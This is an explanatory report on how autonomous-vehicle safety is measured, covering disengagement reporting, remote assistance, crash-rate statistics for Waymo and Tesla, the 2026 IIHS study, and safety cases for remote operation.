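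The last reports under the old rules probably covered the year to 30 November 2025, when test vehicles drove more than nine million miles in California. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Companies had to judge which takeovers safety had *required*. If a test driver took the wheel near a school because children were about to come out, though the car had done nothing wrong, one company might report it and another might not. The regulator's own account also varied. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the legal definition.

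Another was that companies tested on different roads. In this invented example, company A's software is twice as good as company B's on both kinds of road:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 90 disengagements in 9,000 miles | 20 in 1,000 miles |
| Highways | 1 in 1,000 miles | 18 in 9,000 miles |
| All roads | 91 in 10,000 miles | 38 in 10,000 miles |

Company A nevertheless reports more than twice as many disengagements per mile, because it tests mostly in the city. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) proposed mapping where interventions happened and reporting results separately for each type of road, which would correct much of this error. California's reports named the type of road for each disengagement, but calculating a fair rate also requires the miles driven on each type.

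The reports also left out driving on private roads, in other states, and under a deployment permit. California required that permit before a company could charge passengers, so the reports did not cover paid rides. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) criticized the written descriptions for following no common standard. It found the Massachusetts reports even less informative because they did not include how many miles the companies had driven.

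*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats these problems as examples of the general mistake of using records collected for monitoring as if they had been designed for ranking. More data of the same kind would not help, because badly matched miles are just as misleading in larger numbers.

The severity of the disengagements mattered most. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) put the lowest disengagement rate of 2019 at 76 per million miles, and the US crash rate for cars at an estimated 4.7 per million. If every disengagement had prevented a crash, the software alone would have crashed about 16 times as often as human drivers. If one in 16 had, it would have crashed about as often as they did, and if one in 160 had, about a tenth as often. Readers could not tell from the disengagement reports what share had prevented a crash.

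### What California collects now

The rules California adopted in April 2026 drop disengagement reports, which the DMV said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report miles driven, immobilisations and police notices of noncompliance, among other things. Two of the new measures partly replace the old count.

- **System failures.** A company reports each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the ADS from driving reliably.
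- **Hard braking.** During testing, a company reports each time a vehicle in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second (7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. It must also state what kind of object the vehicle thought it was braking for.

Under the draft rules described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, companies testing driverless vehicles would report monthly and those with deployment permits would report quarterly. This should reveal problems sooner than the annual system.

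The hard-braking measure is an improvement because it depends on how the car moves, not on a company's opinion of what safety required. It still needs interpretation, since a car might brake hard correctly for a child or mistakenly for a shadow. It also leaves out 25 mph residential streets and any case in which the car should have braked but didn't.

A more serious weakness is that the new category of system failures clearly covers a broken sensor but less clearly covers bad judgment by software that is working as designed. In Tempe, Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, but its software misclassified her. If the operator took over in time in a similar case, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, and the DMV could reply that the definition includes degraded performance. Until the DMV settles the point, companies may again differ in what they count. The DMV acknowledges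 that it adopted this measure after stakeholders asked it to replace disengagement reporting, partly to avoid burdensome reports of routine events.

None of these measures counts requests for remote assistance, so the figures that Markey sought remain private in California too.

### How a target distorts the count

Once investors or regulators reward a low count, a company has reason to lower it by any available means. Suppose a car requests help with all 1,000 ambiguous scenes it meets in a week. Engineers could improve its perception until it correctly resolved 500 of them alone. They could also lower the confidence the software needs to proceed without help, so that it stopped requesting help with the 500 scenes where it was most confident. If it were wrong in 2% of those, it would make ten mistakes a week that a human agent might have caught. Either change would let the company report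 that requests had halved.

When a car asks for help less often, a reviewer has to check the scenes in which it did not ask. If errors per mile in those scenes stay level or fall, the software has become more capable, but if they rise, it has become overconfident. Waymo's decision to have its cars ask less often at dark traffic signals needs this check, because the change would reduce requests whether or not the cars judge such intersections well.

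A safety driver who knows that each takeover harms the company's record may wait a moment longer before acting, which leaves less time to prevent a crash. A company can also lower its count of takeovers by avoiding difficult streets, which makes the test less useful.

Vogt's comments in 2023 suggest a healthier attitude. In the comment Gizmodo quotes, he said that lowering Cruise's 2–4% rate would save little money, and that human review was valuable in some cases. He was defending his company at a bad moment, but the point holds. Eliminating requests for help is the wrong goal when they take little effort to answer and a wrong guess could injure someone.

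### A minimum useful disclosure

A company could publish five things each quarter without revealing how its software works.

| What to publish | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The type of intervention, using the categories in the invented day | Stops a company from choosing the most flattering count |
| The distance driven, with and without staff on board | Turns totals into rates |
| The conditions: city, type of road, weather and time of day | Allows comparison of like with like |
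| The likely result if no one had helped | Separates a short wait from a crash |
| Errors by the person who helped | Shows whether the help was good |

The likely result of not intervening is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe it. A company can simulate the recorded scene without the human input and sort the outcomes into a few grades, such as no effect, a delay, a blocked road, a traffic violation and a collision. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Even so, a regulator would learn much more from rough grades than from a total count of interventions.

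Suppose that on the invented day, 90 of the 100 changed plans only saved a passenger some time, seven kept a car from blocking a road, and three prevented a traffic violation. Suppose also that wrong answers from agents caused two violations. In that case, remote assistance made the service much smoother but only slightly safer, and none of the original six counts could have shown this.

The companies would be grading their own work. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator usually has both the best data and an interest in the result, and they recommend open methods and independent replication where possible. An outside auditor could regrade a random sample of sessions from the logs. The sample should include driving in which no one intervened, because a car does not request help when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

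## What does a safety record with humans in the system prove?

A crash record describes how a fleet performed with the remote staffing and operating rules it had at the time. A good record can show that a service crashes less often than human drivers do, but it doesn't show how the same vehicles would perform with less help or none.

### Two explanations for one record

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers a million miles, has two crashes and receives 20,000 assists from remote staff. If one assist in 500 prevented a crash, the staff prevented 40 crashes, and the cars would have had 42 without help. If the cars without help would have waited somewhere safe until the problem cleared, they would still have had two.

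The two crashes have a real parallel. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. The 20,000 assists and their effects are invented.

Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on city streets, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. The service in the example therefore crashes half as often as human drivers. Without help, its cars would still crash half as often as human drivers in one case, but about ten times as often as human drivers in the other.

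Remote staff can cause crashes too, so the full sum is:

crashes without help = crashes observed − crashes that staff caused + crashes that staff prevented

If a wrong answer led to one of the two crashes, the cars alone would have had either 41 crashes or one.

This calculation matters to a company that wants to employ fewer staff and to a regulator deciding whether to allow that. A passenger who wants to know whether today's service is safe can ignore it, because today's service includes the staff.

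### Finding out what the staff prevented

The company could start by replaying its logs in a simulator with the human answers removed. It would need a large sample. If a crash has probability p in each replay, the chance of seeing none in n replays is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So for any event that never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

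By this rule, 1,500 random replays without a crash would only rule out rates above one in 500, which still allows for up to 40 prevented crashes. The company would do better to replay all 20,000. The main uncertainty would then be the simulator's predictions of how other drivers would have reacted to a car that stood still where the real one moved on.

Testers can find out whether cars wait safely by deliberately cutting the link. On a closed course, or on the road with a safety driver, they can withhold an answer and see whether the car stays put, parks or tries something risky. The company can also check its simulator against this real behaviour.

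Reviewing wrong answers shows how much the staff influence the cars. The ADS evidently did not reject the false answer about the school bus in Austin. If it follows most false answers, the cars probably rely heavily on correct ones too. They depend less on their staff if the ADS rejects most false answers because its sensors disagree. The review has to include wrong answers that did no harm, because a car can illegally pass a school bus many times without hitting a child.

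### How many miles are enough?

The same 3/n rule applies to miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had no deaths at all, it would need:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

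A single death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, because the 95% upper limit on the fatality rate after one death is about 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven. Measuring a fatality rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers.

Waymo has reached the first of these distances. Its public crash record, updated on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June (Waymo, 2026). The company had reported driving more than four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so its cars probably passed 275 million miles in early July.

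That doesn't settle the question RAND asked, because the calculation requires zero deaths. *Data*, an article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but human fatality statistics include such crashes anyway. If this is the only death so far and there are no more, Waymo would reach 435 million miles around April 2027. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

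Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to show that a fleet has them less often than human drivers do. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its operating areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles. A fleet with no such crashes could show that its rate is lower after about 14 million miles. Waymo has had none in three of its five areas.

| Area | Miles driven | Crashes expected at the human rate | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
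|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles result is strong, and Austin's is borderline. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record. That chance was about 30% when Waymo first published its Atlanta results, after 5.4 million miles.

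### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Across all five areas, Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. It had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, or about three compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

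The table compares injury crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These are Waymo's own calculations, although anyone can download the data and repeat them. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes.

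Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment can't be the main reason for the good result, because the reduction is the same size for airbag crashes, where Waymo makes no adjustment.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics argue that comparing new cars with expensive sensors to old cars and distracted drivers mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo estimates that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. Automatic braking would therefore prevent about one crash in eight, far short of the 82% reduction in the article's title.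 A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo with newer cars, from model years 2018–2021, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. The critics are still right that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Empty cars lower the injury figures because fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

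### The 2026 IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues selected the crashes themselves instead of relying on Waymo's choice. They took every report that companies had sent NHTSA about Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and tried to pick out the crashes that a human driver would have reported to the police.

This was necessary because companies had to report any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas human drivers report much less. NHTSA also publishes counts from these reports, but Espeland (2026) notes in the agency presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that its statistics are not safety claims.

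The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 records, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents during manual driving, incidents that weren't crashes and two with inadequate descriptions, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to costly sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful cases, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver on board.

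Those 64 crashes happened in 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

When Waymo's safety record is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's much smaller mileage. A count of 64 typically varies by chance by about 8 either way (its square root), so the 95% range is roughly a quarter up or down. Infobae suggests that Waymo's mileage is too small to compare directly with the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but more human miles would barely narrow that range.

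The results differ by crash type. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
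| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. According to the paper's abstract, other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, but the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to support a conclusion, but Waymo's longer record up to 2026 points to a large reduction in such crashes.

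Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. The paper reports a difference of 3%, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 4%. The result rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so it means very little.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the comparison group. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers there had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo currently estimates that human drivers have 6.71. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo concentrates on the streets its cars use and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below theirs. The 47% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it compares crashes on busy city streets with crashes across a whole region, and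 because Waymo's count includes injuries that people might not report. Waymo does better on both comparisons, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than a single percentage suggests.

The study also relied on short, often partly redacted descriptions to judge crashes and on Waymo for its mileage, and it had no breakdown of miles by speed limit or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which may partly explain why fewer people were hurt.

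The most serious obstacle to learning what remote staff contribute is in the federal data. The reports list Waymo's cars as having no operator, though the company uses remote assistance, and list Cruise's cars as having a remote operator. The remote operator category does not distinguish people who steer from people who answer questions. The Waymo was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes, but the study doesn't separate cars waiting for advice from cars waiting at a red light. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record who or what was driving just before impact and to define remote driving and remote assistance carefully.

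They also caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a service "safe". David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Why Tesla's crash rate is uncertain

The IIHS study ended six months before Tesla's robotaxi service began, and it calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies published little or no mileage. Dividing Tesla's crash reports by its one million unsupervised miles would not give a fair rate, because two of its three collisions under remote driving happened with a safety monitor on board.

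To compare Tesla's crash rate with the human rate, a critic has to count the miles the cars drove while those crashes happened, and use human crashes of similar severity. Suppose a critic counts ten crash reports and thinks the cars drove between 500,000 and one million miles. The rate would be 10–20 crashes per million miles, or about 2.5 to five times the human rate in the IIHS study. But Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the reports they read described crashes serious enough for a person to call the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's reports, the rate would be 2.2–4.4 per million miles, which ranges from about half the human rate to slightly above it.

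The 22% is probably too low for Tesla, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, just before the service opened. A fair estimate would need the full description of each crash.

A company's count of its own crashed cars is comparable only with the national count of crashed vehicles, which is higher than the count of crashes. Waymo points out in explaining its method that about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. That works out to 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look 1.7 times as dangerous.

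The monitors create the same problem as the assists in the invented case. A monitor who stops a car in time keeps a crash out of the record, so a supervised fleet's record may make its software look safer than it is. Monitors could also make the software look worse, if they stop cars abruptly or call in a remote driver who hits a fence. A count of the times monitors acted, with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, would help separate these effects.

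The unsupervised miles are more relevant to how the cars perform without monitors, but a million miles is a small sample. Even with no crashes of any kind, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be three per million miles, not far below the human rate. We would learn almost nothing from a million miles without a serious injury, because human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. No one can therefore conclude from Tesla's crash reports that its unsupervised cars are safer than human drivers, and critics would need better mileage figures to show that they are more dangerous.

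### When a record transfers

A company with a good safety record will want to use it as evidence that its next step is safe. The evidence is strongest when the next step changes little. Another million miles with the same cars, streets, software and staff should go much like the last million.

Roads and driver behaviour differ between cities. Waymo has some evidence that its performance carries over, because its injury rate was well below its estimate for human drivers in all five areas. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June 2026 announcement that this consistency strengthens the conclusions. But the five areas have little snow, and Waymo chose when to enter each. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company now operates in 15 cities, so most of them are outside the published record.

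The safety record doesn't cover freeways either, so the reductions on surface streets are no reason to expect the same at 65 mph. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites.

New software is harder to assess because Waymo combines miles from every version. The company argues that researchers commonly pool data this way and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are fair, but a pooled record can still hide a bad update. If new software doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, the expected number over the next 50 million miles would rise from about 0.5, based on Waymo's past rate, to about 1, and nobody could tell the difference from chance. If it also doubled the rate of crashes with any injury, those would rise from about 33 to 67, which would be obvious. Waymo could therefore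 use these more common crashes as an early warning, provided the fault also caused minor injuries.

Some faults would not appear in any of these statistics. The 2025 software error that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses is an example, because Waymo reported no collisions from it.

As a fleet grows, everyday performance may not change if the company hires agents in step with requests for help, but a power cut will bring more requests at once. Reducing staff is riskier still when nobody has measured what they prevent. Leaving a random tenth of requests unanswered would add four crashes to the original two in the version of the invented case where the staff prevented 40, but none in the other version. Until a company knows which version is closer to the truth, it can't use its record with one agent for every 43 cars to justify one for every 100.

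### A safety case for remote operation

These gaps are a reason to require a safety case as well as a crash record. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should address. Philip Koopman led its development. The standard lets developers choose their own tests and sets no maximum crash rate, but it requires evidence for each claim, monitoring once the product is in use, and an independent assessment.

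The part of the safety case that covers remote operation would need to support at least five claims. The table outlines them and follows the general approach of UL 4600, but the list is not taken from the standard.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is safe without a link | Tests that cut the link in traffic, at construction sites and during a manoeuvre; records of every real loss of connection |
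| It is safe under delay | Tests with late commands or answers, including after the scene has changed |
| It is safe after wrong advice | Agents' measured error rate; tests in which staff deliberately give false answers |
| There are enough staff in a shared emergency | Drills with a citywide surge in requests, some agents missing and part of the phone network down |
| Intruders cannot take control | Attempted break-ins by outside specialists; limits on what one stolen account can do |

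Testing the first claim takes many trials. If a company cuts the link 300 times without a dangerous stop, the true rate of dangerous stops could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a fleet that loses its connection 1,000 times a week might make ten of them. Real connection losses can supply the extra data, as long as the company records where each car stopped and whether it got in anyone's way.

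The test for delay depends on the kind of help. A remote driver needs a speed limit that allows for the longest video and command delays the system will accept. For remote assistance, testers could delay an agent's approval of a path by ten seconds, have a pedestrian step into the path before the approval arrives, and see whether the car checks the path again.

To estimate how often wrong advice causes crashes, the company has to combine several rates. Suppose that agents give 10,000 answers a week that affect safety and 1% are wrong. If the ADS rejects half of the wrong ones, it acts on 50. If one in 100 of those leads to a crash, bad advice will cause a crash every two weeks on average. The company could improve any of these rates, but it has to measure all of them to know which matters most. An audit of training and procedures, such as TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, covers only part of this.

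Miles driven are a poor measure of how ready a fleet is for an emergency that affects many cars at once. Waymo's 271 million miles include very few citywide power cuts, and all the cars caught in one depend on the same overloaded staff. The San Francisco outage is therefore closer to one test of readiness than to thousands. A drill can test a larger surge in requests for help than any the fleet has faced.

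A clean record is even weaker evidence about security. The 3/n rule assumes that the future resembles the past, but an intruder looks for a weakness that nobody has used before and may attack many cars at once. The harm an intruder could do also depends on what staff can control. Someone who takes over a remote driver's account could steer a car, while someone with an assistant's account could give false answers that the ADS might reject. The company therefore needs to show both how hard it is to break in and what an intruder could do afterward.

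Koopman argues that crash dashboards can work as public relations. In Infobae's summary, he says aggregate figures play down rare situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo replies that it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are "safe enough" before it releases software. It says the crash record is a later check and was never meant to establish this. It also says its statistics include any collision with a Waymo that has stopped unexpectedly.

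Waymo's reply addresses the collisions but not cars that block a street or an ambulance without hitting anything. That risk belongs in the safety case, but outsiders have seen too little of Waymo's evidence on remote operation to judge how well the safety case covers it.

Koopman objects that a car that calls for help isn't really autonomous. Waymo answers that remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. If so, the safety case should treat assistance as a working part of the system, with a known failure rate like the brakes. Companies that regard their request and error rates as trade secrets could still show them in confidence to an independent assessor, who could publish a judgment on each of the five claims without the figures.
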